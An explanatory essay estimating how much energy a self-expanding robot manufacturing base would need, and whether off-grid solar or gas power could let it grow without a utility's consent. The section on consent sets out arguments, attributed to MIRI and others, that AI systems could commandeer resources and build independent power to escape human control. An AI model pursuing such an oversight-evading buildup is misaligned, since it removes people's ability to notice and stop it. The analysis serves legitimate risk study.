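# Off-grid and behind-the-meter energy for a self-expanding manufacturing base

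## Factories that build factories, and why their power supply matters

A self-expanding manufacturing base is a group of factories, machines and robots whose output includes more factories, machines and robots. No such base exists yet. Machine tools already cut parts for other machine tools, but industry still depends on human workers, and factories can't produce more of them. AI that could control robots as well as a skilled worker uses their hands would remove that limit, which is why researchers who study advanced AI take the idea seriously. A self-expanding base would need a great deal of electricity, which large users normally buy from a public grid. Whether it could power itself instead, with solar panels, batteries or gas generators, affects how fast it could grow and who could stop it.

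If a workshop of robots and machine tools can build a complete copy of itself in one year, robots included, and each copy does the same, there will be two workshops after one year, four after two years, and 1,024 after ten. The doubling time, which is how long the manufacturing base takes to double its productive capacity, is one year in this example. If each workshop draws one megawatt (MW) of electricity, demand grows over the ten years from one megawatt to about one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts), the output of a large power station, and half of that supply has to be added in the final year.

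The growth rate, r, is the continuous proportional growth in capacity per year. Capacity grows as e^(rt), so it doubles every (ln 2)/r years, or about 0.69/r. It doubles once a year when r is 0.69 and about every eight months when r is 1.

### Where the idea stands in the AI debate

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, according to Binder's *AI industrial takeoff, part 1*. Others expect far more radical change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 of robot factories that copy themselves until they cover the Nevada desert. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give a more careful version in *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They divide the process into three stages.

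In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, wearing cameras and microphones while AI systems advise and coordinate them. Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs. Their estimate includes only gains from labour and organisation. Ten times the output would presumably take far more electricity and fuel than industry uses now.

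Fully autonomous robot factories come next. Machines spread over many factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they can reproduce the whole set, though no single robot copies itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures and growth could become extremely fast. In the later podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call these two stages autonomous replicators and atomically precise manufacturing. A self-expanding manufacturing base that engineers could recognise today belongs to the middle stage, that of the robot factories.

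For the start of that middle stage, Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time of robots at about a year. They get there by two routes:

- They compare what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves. US manufacturing in 2022 added value worth a little under half of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that by a factor of two to four.
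- They ask how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers on $40,000 each earns back its price in five months. Building new factories in a hurry is expensive, though, and this pushes the estimate up to one or two years, before savings on human office work bring it down to roughly a year again. They give this route less weight.

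The paper's estimate of the doubling time is uncertain. The main text gives "on the order of a year", but the appendix gives "a few years" under real-world conditions. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Both routes also measure in dollars. The first counts only the manufacturing sector's capital, which excludes the power stations that supply the factories, so a base that had to build those as well would grow more slowly. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay *The industrial explosion* made the related point that if solar panels power the factories, the doubling time cannot be shorter than the time a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it.

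*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses a method that includes the power stations. It starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The entry for aluminium smelting, for instance, records the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann uses such tables to calculate the fastest growth possible if the economy puts everything it makes back into making more. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applies this method to the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips that the economy also has to produce.

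He finds a doubling roughly every year, and in well under two years once he adds construction delays. The present economy grows so much more slowly mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes. An automated economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double every 20 months. And one that gave up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would, at today's production costs, need closer to two years than one. The choice of power supply alone can therefore change the growth rate by something like a factor of two. (Binder's model describes a complete national economy. A small group would start with a few of those 402 industries and buy the rest.)

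The stakes are military as much as economic. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and an automated industry needs no defence workers to turn that production into weapons. Davidson and Hadshar add that many of the ways AI systems could overthrow humanity involve control of new physical infrastructure.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree sharply about when "self-sufficient AI" will be possible. Cotra uses the term for AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing without any human labour, even to maintain the power plants that run them. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty, partly because building factories and getting regulatory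 approval take time.

### The argument from consent, and the reply

Lee has also argued that a hostile buildup would come to the authorities' attention. In a comment on one of his own essays in his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers that wants to build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, he says, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would first require ports and airports, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

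Robots that do the work would take care of the suspicious recruits. The permits and the deliveries would remain.

*A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), an essay responding to Aschenbrenner, names energy and data as the two major limits on rapid AI progress. It also argues that a robot workforce would require changes across the whole world economy, including moving goods and getting plans approved, and that these would take decades at best.

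Together, the permit and energy arguments make a fairly natural case for scepticism. Heavy industry runs on grid power, and large customers need approval to connect. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), US grid operators first simulate how a big new load would change power flows at times of peak demand. If part of the network would overload, the utility has to estimate the cost of an upgrade and build it before the customer gets full service. The utility therefore learns years in advance where the site is and how much power it will use, and the utility, its regulators or the government could refuse the connection or cut it later. On this view, a self-expanding base can grow only as far as they let it.

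Some argue that a self-expanding manufacturing base could make its own power. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, predicts that people will willingly hand much of the economy over to superintelligent systems. Those systems could then commandeer these resources, or at least use them to set up "their own independent power supply and supply chains". *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI could rely on human infrastructure, and use existing robots to build better robot factories, until it no longer needed that infrastructure. Binder makes a related argument about regulation: an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so if one US state banned the robots, the buildup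 would move to a neighboring state.

These arguments leave the question largely unsettled. The MIRI writer sets aside the details of how an AI might build an independent base and gives no figure for its size or speed. Binder's move to a neighboring jurisdiction would still require a government's consent, and a private power plant removes the need for a utility but not for a building permit. The reply could still be right about electricity, but that depends on quantities its proponents mostly do not provide.

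### Power, energy and the meter

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which energy is used, so a one-kilowatt heater uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy in an hour. The biggest US battery factories draw about 115 megawatts (MW), according to Works in Progress, and the first phase of TSMC's chip plant in Arizona will draw 200 MW. A battery factory running at 115 MW all year would use about a billion kWh. A factory's power draw determines how large a generator or grid connection it needs, and its total energy use determines how much fuel or sunlight it takes.

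Generators rarely run at maximum output all year. A power plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum output. At a capacity factor of 25 percent, for example, a solar farm would need a maximum output of 460 MW to match that battery factory's annual consumption. It would also need to store its midday surplus for the night.

The embodied energy of a product is all the energy used to make it, from raw material to finished article. A power system's energy payback time is how long it must run to generate that much energy. In a round-number example from Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. The payback time limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow. In practice the base would grow more slowly than this limit, because its energy must also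 run the mines, smelters and machine shops, and only part of it, the reinvested share (f), goes into building new power supply.

Some energy figures count primary energy (the fuel burned), while others count delivered electricity (what arrives at the point of use). Power stations that burn fuel lose half to two-thirds of its energy as heat, so one kWh of electricity counts as two to three kWh of primary energy. Embodied energy is usually given as primary energy, so dividing it by a panel's electrical output without converting makes the payback time two to three times too long.

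The last set of terms describes how a site relates to the grid. A meter counts electricity at the point where a customer's wires join the public network, and generation on the customer's side of that point is behind the meter, whether or not the site also uses the grid. Captive power is generation that one industrial user builds, or has built, for its own use. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, sort sites into four types:

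- Grid-supplied: the public network feeds the site, and the site's own generators are only for backup.
- Grid-parallel: both the site's own generators and the grid can feed it.
- Export-only: the site runs on its own generation and may sell power to the grid, but may not draw on the grid for its own needs.
- Off-grid: the site runs on its own generation and has no operating connection at all.

Grid-parallel sites vary in how much they depend on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to import 250 MW. On a normal day it needs no grid power. If all of its own generation fails, it has to replace or do without at least 750 MW.

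For the argument about consent, the important distinction is between off-grid sites and all others. Even an export-only site usually shares an electrical system with the grid, and a connection can bring obligations. By May 2026, Texas regulators had approved two arrangements that pair a data centre with an existing power plant. Within 30 minutes of an instruction from the grid operator, the data centre must cut its consumption or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the public network. A connected site can temporarily "island" by opening the breaker and running alone, but the utility still knows it is there.

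Many sites start off-grid on their own generators because a utility connection takes so long, then keep the generators as backup once they are connected. The wait for a US data centre can now reach seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, and developers at 46 planned sites have decided to build their own power plants, mostly gas-fired. A self-expanding base would have even more reason to build its own. If it doubled in size every year, a seven-year wait would mean missing seven doublings, or a factor of 128 in size.

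Whether a base could operate without the grid depends on three questions. How much energy does one doubling take? How fast can the power supply grow if the energy for that growth must come from its own output or from purchased fuel? Who would notice the base if it never dealt with a utility?

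## How much energy one doubling takes

Most of the energy needed to double a self-expanding manufacturing base goes into materials, because turning ore into metal or oil into plastic takes far more energy than cutting, welding and assembling the result. *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni et al., 2013) lists steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium as the five materials that account for most of the energy used worldwide to make materials. A factory needs little paper, but it needs copper for wiring and motors and silicon for chips.

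### Energy per kilogram

Embodied energy varies greatly between materials. Binder uses these figures, in megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, to work out the energy needed to build power equipment. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ.

| Material | Energy to make it today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 7 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Polyethylene and polypropylene (common plastics) | 28 | 16 to 18 |
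| Silicon | 66 | 8 |
| Concrete | 0.8 | close to zero |

The figures seem to count electricity as delivered. An aluminium smelter uses about 15 kWh per kilogram of metal, which is 54 MJ. *A key feedback loop* (Daehn, Allanore and Olivetti, 2024), a study of how metals and power supply depend on each other, puts refining the ore at about 12 MJ more. Together they make up most of the 76 MJ. In primary energy, which includes the power stations' losses, aluminium would take between 130 and 185 MJ per kilogram.

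Iron ore consists mainly of iron and oxygen, and no technology can separate them with less than a minimum amount of energy, which chemists call the Gibbs free energy. Aluminium binds oxygen much more tightly than iron does, so its minimum is about four times higher.

For the bulk metals, industry is fairly close to this limit. According to Binder, the best steel plants and aluminium smelters use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. The smelter's 54 MJ of electricity, for instance, is 1.9 times the chemical minimum of 29 MJ. Daehn and colleagues describe an experimental process that extracts iron with electricity instead of coal. It uses 2,600 kWh per tonne, or 9.4 MJ per kilogram, which is only about a quarter less than today's 13 MJ.

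*How resource-efficient is the global steel industry?* finds that steelmaking from ore is only 29 percent efficient in terms of exergy, the useful work that energy could do. If all ore-based plants matched the best available ones, the whole steel industry would need 26 percent less exergy. *Industry 1.61803*, a paper on reducing demand for materials, estimates that industry could cut its energy intensity by at most 27 percent, and expects the savings to be expensive and slow. Energy makes up around a third of the cost of crude steel, so steelmakers have already had good reason to save it.

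Getting closer to the minimum energy would also require more equipment, such as extra stages to recover waste heat. An ordinary steel company can spread the cost of that equipment over thirty years. But for a base that doubles every year, anything that makes the next copy heavier or more complicated slows growth, so the less efficient furnace might well be the better choice.

For copper, most of the energy goes into moving and crushing rock. Much copper ore contains sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes, so the minimum is below zero. But miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Daehn and colleagues project that the average ore will fall from 0.7 percent copper to 0.3 percent by 2050, and assume that this will triple the energy for mining and concentrating the ore.

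The silicon figure is probably much too low for chips. Refining silicon, casting it and slicing it into wafers takes about twenty times as much electricity per unit as aluminium, according to Daehn and colleagues. If the unit is a kilogram, that is around 300 kWh, or over 1,000 MJ. Chips weigh so little that this barely changes an energy budget calculated by weight, but it matters when deciding what the base should make itself.

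### A worked budget

Suppose a base consists of 100,000 tonnes of plant, about the weight of a large aircraft carrier, and is 80 percent steel, 10 percent aluminium, 5 percent copper and 5 percent plastics. With the figures above, each kilogram takes about 21 MJ. Counting the smelters' electricity as primary energy adds 5 to 11 MJ, for a total of about 30 MJ of primary energy per kilogram.

Doubling the base takes 100 million kilograms times 30 MJ per kilogram, or 3 petajoules (a petajoule is a billion megajoules). Spread over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that is an average of 95 MW. The average power is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so a one-month doubling needs 12 times as much, about 1,140 MW.

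The load would rise from about 66 MW to 132 MW over the year as the base grew, with more plant added in December than in January. A power supply sized for the average load would be too small for about half the year. The next doubling would take twice as much energy.

These figures are for primary energy, so they overstate the power the base would have to supply. Dividing them by two or three to get electricity would understate it, because most of the energy used to make steel comes from coal that goes straight into the furnace. With electricity counted as delivered and fuel by its energy content, the materials take 67 MW over a one-year doubling. A base with no coal would have to make its iron with electricity, which would bring the figure to just under 60 MW if the experimental process worked at scale.

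Aluminium makes up a tenth of the weight but more than a third of that energy. Another 100,000 tonnes of concrete for floors and foundations would double the weight of the base but add less than 3 MW.

The electricity a smelter draws while making aluminium for the next copy of the base is already counted in the aluminium's embodied energy, so adding a separate running load for smelters and furnaces would count it twice. Shaping the metal and powering the robots and computers take additional energy.

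Binder's figures for building a power line come to about 3 MJ per kilogram for shaping and assembly. Applying that to the whole plant gives roughly 10 MW. This is a crude estimate, since a gearbox needs much more machining than a pylon.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of LessWrong posts detailing his model, gives about 1 kW for a working robot and 12 kW for a server with eight graphics processors. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a million billion calculations per second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. One server can do about thirty times that, so it could control thirty robots at once. In a base with 10,000 robots, the robots draw 10 MW and their computers draw 4 MW.

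The number of robots is a guess, and the computing is even more uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and if each robot needed a hundred times more computing than his central estimate, the computers would draw 400 MW, over four times as much as everything else. But AI software tends to need less computing for a given task each year, and a robot that only tightens bolts presumably doesn't need as much computing as a whole human brain.

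A base of this size that makes its own materials needs about 91 MW in total to double in one year, less than the 115 MW that the biggest US battery factories draw. For the base to double in one month, the robots would also have to do twelve times as much work per day, and the total would be about 1.1 GW.

### Binder's model of a whole economy

The budget above depends on guesses about what a base contains and how many robots it needs. Binder's input-output model replaces most of these guesses with government data on a complete economy.

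An imaginary economy with a single industry, which makes machines that make more machines, illustrates the calculation. For each dollar's worth of machines it produces in a year, the industry needs 50 cents' worth of machines in its factories. It uses up 40 cents' worth of its output as parts and 10 cents' worth to replace worn-out machines, which leaves 50 cents' worth for expansion. That equals the value of the machines it already has, so the growth rate is 0.50/0.50, or 1 a year, and the economy doubles about every eight months.

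With hundreds of industries that all supply each other, the same sum needs matrices, which are tables of numbers. Binder goes through these steps:

1. He takes the 2017 US tables and works out how many dollars of each product an industry uses up for each dollar of its own output. This gives him a matrix, A.
2. He works out from records of equipment and buildings how much of each kind an industry has to own per dollar of yearly output (matrix B), and how much of it wears out each year (matrix D).
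3. He replaces the workers. Each industry buys computing in place of its staff, and robots in place of the staff who do physical work. A robot costs $30,000 in his central case, and a server costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre.
4. He assumes that all plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stops for maintenance and cooling. The same equipment then produces more.
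5. He sets household consumption and foreign trade to zero and looks for a mix of industries, v, that can all grow at the same rate r. The condition is (I − A − D)v = rBv, where I is the identity matrix, which stands for total output. The left side is what remains of output after parts and repairs, and the right side is the new equipment that growth requires. The solution gives the maximum growth rate.

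The first version of this calculation gives a growth rate of 0.79 a year. Binder has written that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his table in the LessWrong series the rate falls to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from under eleven months to a year and a half.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also removes the things a factory has only because people work there, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems. The maximum growth rate then rises to 1.15 a year, or a doubling about every seven months.

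The same matrices give a payback time for each industry. For steel, this is how long the mills would have to run to make all the steel used to build them, including the steel that went into their machines and materials. The economy's growth rate can't exceed one divided by this time. If steel's payback time is 18 days, the growth rate can't exceed about 20 per year, even if everything except steel were available without limit.

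Binder calculates the payback times for today's energy mix, and again for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms:

| Industry | Payback with today's energy mix (days) | Payback when electrified and solar-powered (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Electric power generation | 30 | 572 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Machine shops | 19 | 19 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
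| Material handling equipment | 17 | 17 |
| Computing | 10 | 10 |

Every industry in the first column could replace itself within six weeks, but the economy as a whole needs seven months to double. Each payback time counts only how much of its own product an industry needs. Steel mills also need machine tools, machine tools need electronics, and all of them need power, and these demands add up.

Energy matters most. Oil and gas extraction and power generation have the two longest payback times with today's energy mix, and in the solar-powered economy power generation is far slower than anything else. The solar farms alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year, and the whole economy's maximum falls from 1.15 to 0.48, a doubling about every 17 months. (The 572 days comes from dollar accounts and includes everything that goes into the farms. Engineers estimate a solar system's energy payback time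 directly, from the energy in its parts.)

The 0.48 figure also seems to leave out batteries. An earlier version of the model included four hours of storage at the costs expected for 2030, and its growth rate fell from 0.79 with fossil fuels to 0.45. With nuclear power, the growth rate was 0.50. Those figures include the offices, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.48.

When Binder sets the energy that every industry uses to zero, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which is a doubling every five or six months. Machine tools, steel and the other industries that make equipment then limit growth. A base with today's production methods therefore couldn't double in a month even if its electricity were free, and the 1.1 GW in the worked budget would apply only to factories that are much lighter or faster than current ones.

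An engineer who read the third part of Binder's series suggests building everything at a fifth of normal size, because most industrial processes run faster when the machines and products are smaller. He had made his own estimate for a machine shop that copies itself, and reckons that at this size the shop could double in about five weeks, though he admits that ovens, heat flow and electric motors don't scale this way. Building smaller wouldn't save much energy per tonne, because a kilogram of steel takes the same energy to make whatever its shape. A hundred thousand tonnes of miniature factory that doubled in five weeks would still need nearly 1 GW of primary energy for its materials.

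Daehn and colleagues study the same mutual dependence between power plants and metal production worldwide, and find it much less of a problem. They estimate that building a low-carbon electricity system would take at most 22 exajoules a year (EJ, a thousand petajoules), compared with the 38 EJ a year that the energy industry now uses to run itself. But the fastest-growing source of electricity in their study expands about twentyfold by 2050, doubling every six or seven years. A base that doubled every year would have to supply the same energy more than six times as fast.

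### What the model leaves out

The 1.15 figure assumes that new factories start work as soon as they have their equipment. In practice, materials sit in half-finished buildings while the rest of the economy grows. A base that doubles every year grows by 41 percent during a six-month wait before those materials produce anything. When Binder gives each industry a delay based on the fastest demonstrated construction, the maximum growth rate drops from 1.15 to 0.88 a year. He allows no time for permits, which many people would consider the slowest part.

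Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The tables describe the average American plant in 2017, when wages were high and expensive machines were worth buying to save labour. Factories in 1947 used more workers and less equipment, and with cheap robots they would grow more than twice as fast as modern ones. Binder uses the best method from several decades for each industry, adds better management and cheaper, shorter-lived machines, and gets as high as 1.84 a year even with construction delays. His central estimate for existing methods is between 1 and 2, but he calls several of the adjustments uncertain.

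The equipment data are also coarser than the list of industries. They cover only about 70 industry groups, so each detailed industry takes its group's average, and the model treats machine-tool makers as if they needed as much equipment as machinery makers in general. Binder's money figures are only a proxy for tonnes and kilowatt-hours, though he argues that the tables are detailed enough to follow the physical quantities closely.

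Depletion is a smaller worry, because a base that is a tiny fraction of the world economy would face it only after many doublings. According to the first part of the series, building enough plant for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil.

For a small group, the model's most important omission is probably minimum plant size. The model lets every industry scale smoothly to whatever the others need, so the computing industry can be a tiny share of the economy and still recoup what went into it in ten days. Real chip plants are built only at very large scale. The base in the worked budget needs about 330 servers, with fewer than 2,700 processors, to run its robots. The first phase of TSMC's Arizona plant, at 200 MW, will draw more than twice as much power as that whole base. No one would build such a plant to make a few thousand chips, so the base would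 buy them.

### Buying materials instead of making them

A small group could buy much of what Binder's self-contained economy has to make for itself. When it buys a tonne of aluminium, the smelter has already used the electricity needed to produce the metal. Adding to the world's stock of factories still takes the same amount of energy, but the base doesn't have to generate the part its suppliers use.

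For 100,000 tonnes of new plant in a year, the difference looks like this, with electricity counted as delivered:

| Load | Base makes its own materials (MW) | Base buys its materials (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 tonnes of steel | 33 | 0 |
| 10,000 tonnes of aluminium | 24 | 0 |
| 5,000 tonnes of copper | 6 | 0 |
| 5,000 tonnes of plastics | 4 | 0 |
| Shaping and assembly | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 robots | 10 | 10 |
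| Computers for the robots | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 91 | 24 |

A base that buys its materials needs about a quarter of the power of one that mines and smelts its own. The true difference is likely to be larger, because the base also wouldn't need the mines and smelters, or those of the 10,000 robots that would work in them. If the doubling time were one month, the base that buys its materials would need roughly 290 MW and the other roughly 1.1 GW.

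A base could also buy only the items that take the most energy to make. Buying 10,000 tonnes of aluminium cuts the power from 91 to 67 MW. Buying steel scrap would save power too. *How resource-efficient is the global steel industry?* puts the efficiency of steelmaking from scrap at 66 percent, more than twice that of steelmaking from ore, so a base that melted scrap could cut its steel load from 33 MW to perhaps 15 MW. It would need electric furnaces but no iron ore and little or no coal.

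At the other extreme, the base could buy finished machine tools and motors and only assemble them on site. Its power use would fall to little more than what its robots and computers need. But it would hardly be self-expanding, since outside factories would make most of its new equipment, and its growth would depend on its budget and on what suppliers were willing to sell.

The base can also get its power supply from outside. If it buys solar panels, the panel maker has already used the energy needed to make them, so their energy payback time doesn't limit how fast the base can add power.

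## How solar energy payback time caps growth

A base that makes its own solar panels has to build each new one with electricity from the panels it already has. Suppose a panel takes a year to generate the energy that went into it, and the base puts all of its electricity into making more panels. The fleet then doubles in about eight months, less than a full year, because new panels start generating during the year and their electricity goes into making still more panels.

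Write P for the fleet's average output and T for the payback time in years. By definition, each extra megawatt of average output takes T megawatt-years of energy to build. If the base spends a share f of its electricity on new panels, its output grows by fP/T per year. Dividing by P gives the growth rate:

r = f / T

With a payback time of one year, the fleet doubles every eight months if f = 1 (r = 1) and every 17 months if f = 0.5 (r = 0.5).

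Over a life of about 20 years, a solar panel generates many times the energy used to make it, but in a fleet that doubles every year, most of that output comes too late to affect the growth rate. Half of the panels in such a fleet are less than a year old.

At f = 1, all of the base's electricity would go into making new panels, leaving none for anything else. The 100,000-tonne base in the worked budget needed about 91 MW to double in a year, not counting the electricity used to expand its power supply. Doubling in a year means r = 0.69, so with a one-year payback time, 69 percent of the electricity has to go into new panels. The 91 MW is the remaining 31 percent, so the base needs about 300 MW in total.

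If the base took 17 months to double, its factories and robots would need about 66 MW, and making its panels would take another 66 MW. That is less than half the power supply needed to double in 12 months. With a payback time of 1.57 years, Binder's figure for a solar-powered economy, doubling in a year would take 109 percent of the base's electricity, so it would be impossible at any size. Binder's economy grows at 0.48 a year, so by the same formula about three-quarters of its electricity goes into new power supply.

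### Delays and new factories

The formula assumes that a panel starts generating as soon as the base has spent the energy to make it. In reality someone purifies the silicon weeks or months before the finished panel reaches a field. The electricity spent today builds panels that start work after a delay t, by which time the base is larger by a factor of e^(rt) and needs that many more panels to keep up. In effect the payback time is longer by the same factor:

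r = f / (T × e^(rt))

Since r appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by repeated substitution. With a payback time of one year, f = 1 and a three-month delay, a first guess of r = 1 gives a factor of 1.28, which allows a growth rate of only 0.78 per year. The delay matters less at that slower rate, so the next round gives 0.82, and further rounds stay close to that. The delay therefore raises the doubling time from eight months to ten.

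| Delay before first power | Growth rate at f = 1 | Doubling time at f = 1 (months) | Growth rate at f = 0.5 | Doubling time at f = 0.5 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 | 0.50 | 17 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 10 | 0.45 | 19 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 12 | 0.41 | 20 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 15 | 0.35 | 24 |

Delays hold back a fast-growing base more than a slow-growing one. Binder does the same calculation with a separate lead time for each production step, weighted by the step's energy use, so a slow step that uses little energy hardly affects the result. Most of the delay would probably come from transport and waiting between factories, so a base that kept its whole panel industry on one site would have an advantage.

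The factories that make the panels also take energy to build. An ordinary company can spread that energy over decades of production, but in a base that doubles every year, the average machine is less than a year and a half old. Binder accounts for this with a breakeven time, the time a plant must run before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy used to build it. He calculates 38 days for aluminium smelting and 235 days for semiconductors from the 2017 US tables.

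If panel factories had a breakeven time of three months, the payback time would rise from 1 year to 1 + 0.25r years, where r is the growth rate per year, and the maximum growth rate would fall from 1 to 0.83 per year. A three-month delay would reduce it by nearly the same amount. With both, the maximum is about 0.71 per year, or a doubling every 12 months.

### Where the energy goes

Most solar panels start as quartz, which furnaces reduce to silicon using carbon and a lot of electricity. Refiners purify the silicon into polysilicon, which other plants melt and grow into large crystals called ingots. Diamond-coated wires slice the ingots into wafers. Cell factories turn the wafers into solar cells, and module factories seal the cells between sheets of glass and plastic, usually in an aluminium frame. The panel then needs a mounting structure, cables and an inverter, which converts its direct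 current to alternating current.

The early steps of making a solar panel use the most energy. Willis and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability outlook for leading silicon photovoltaic technologies from 2023–2034 in Europe*, attribute about 40 percent of a panel's climate impact to the wafer, mainly because purifying silicon and growing ingots takes so much electricity. They find that the wafer and the other module parts contribute about equally to fossil fuel use. Glass furnaces need a great deal of energy, and the plastic that seals the cells, which accounts for 9 percent of the total, comes from oil and gas.

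The metal parts add less to the payback time. The frame of a 400-watt panel might weigh 2.5 kg. At 76 MJ per kilogram of aluminium, the panel would generate the energy used to make its frame in about three weeks at a site with a 25 percent capacity factor. A ground-mounted solar farm might use 35 to 40 kg of steel per kilowatt, which would add another three weeks or so.

Panels now take much less energy to make than they used to. According to pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026), thinner sawing wires waste less silicon as dust, wafers are thinner, and ingot makers melt down more of their offcuts. Panels also generate more electricity per square metre. In the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems' *Photovoltaics Report*, Philipps and Warmuth (2026) put the efficiency of commercial silicon panels at just under 25 percent,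 up from about 17 percent ten years ago.

The data behind such estimates are still patchy. *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues) draws on 83 factory assessments that cover about 29 percent of the world's polysilicon capacity but only 7 percent of its cell capacity. Estimates also often omit factory equipment. Willis and colleagues leave it out, and the International Energy Agency's solar programme, IEA PVPS, asks analysts in its guidelines to include it only if they have data.

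### Published payback times

Philipps and Warmuth give an energy payback time of about one year, depending on location. For one type of Chinese-made rooftop panel, an earlier edition of the same survey gave 0.44 years in India and 1.42 in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021). For a small rooftop system in Europe, Frischknecht's *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (2022) gives 1.2 years with silicon panels and 0.9 with cadmium telluride, a thin-film material.

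| Estimate | What it describes | Payback time (years) | Fastest doubling at f = 1, no delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pv magazine, India | Silicon panels on a roof, primary energy | 0.44 | 4 |
| Frischknecht, cadmium telluride | Roof in Europe, non-renewable primary energy | 0.9 | 7 |
| Philipps and Warmuth | Typical system, varies with location | about 1 | 8 |
| Frischknecht, silicon | Roof in Europe, non-renewable primary energy | 1.2 | 10 |
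| pv magazine, Canada | Silicon panels on a roof, primary energy | 1.42 | 12 |
| Binder | Solar farms in an all-electric US economy, from dollar accounts | 1.57 | 13 |

These figures can't go directly into the growth formula, because most of them use a convention that makes solar look better than it would be for a closed, all-electric base. IEA PVPS's *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment* (2020) set out the standard calculation, which divides the primary energy invested in the system by its net annual output. The energy invested covers making the materials and manufacturing, transporting, installing and eventually disposing of the system. The net annual output is the electricity generated in a year, divided by the efficiency of the local grid, minus the energy needed for that year's maintenance.

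Dividing a panel's output by the grid's efficiency counts each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity as the two to three kilowatt-hours of fuel that power stations would have burned to supply it. This makes sense for a panel that feeds a grid with fossil power stations. But a closed base that runs on solar power has no such stations, so its panels save no fuel.

The difference this makes depends on how much of the manufacturing energy is electricity. A system that generates 2,000 kWh a year might take 1,000 kWh of electricity and 1,000 kWh of fuel to make. If one kilowatt-hour of electricity counts as 2.5 kWh of primary energy, the energy input is 2,500 + 1,000 = 3,500 kWh and the yearly output is 5,000 kWh, so the payback time is 0.7 years.

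If the base replaces the fuel with electricity, one kilowatt-hour for another, it spends 2,000 kWh to build a system that generates 2,000 kWh a year, so the payback time is one year. The convention overstates the ceiling on growth by more than 40 percent. If the factories had used only electricity from the start, both methods would give one year.

The one-for-one replacement of fuel energy with electricity is only a rough estimate. An electric furnace loses less heat than one that burns gas, so it may need less energy. But carbon also strips the oxygen from quartz and iron ore, and replacing it with hydrogen made from electricity would take more energy.

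Frischknecht's figures count only non-renewable energy, so if a polysilicon plant runs on hydropower, its electricity counts as almost nothing. A closed base has to count that electricity in full, because every kilowatt-hour has to come from its own panels.

The grid also affects comparisons between countries. The payback time in Canada is more than three times that in India, which is probably more than sunshine alone can explain. India burns a lot of coal in inefficient power stations, so each kilowatt-hour of solar power is credited with saving more fuel there than in Canada, which gets most of its electricity from hydropower. A base in India would benefit from the sunshine but not from this larger credit.

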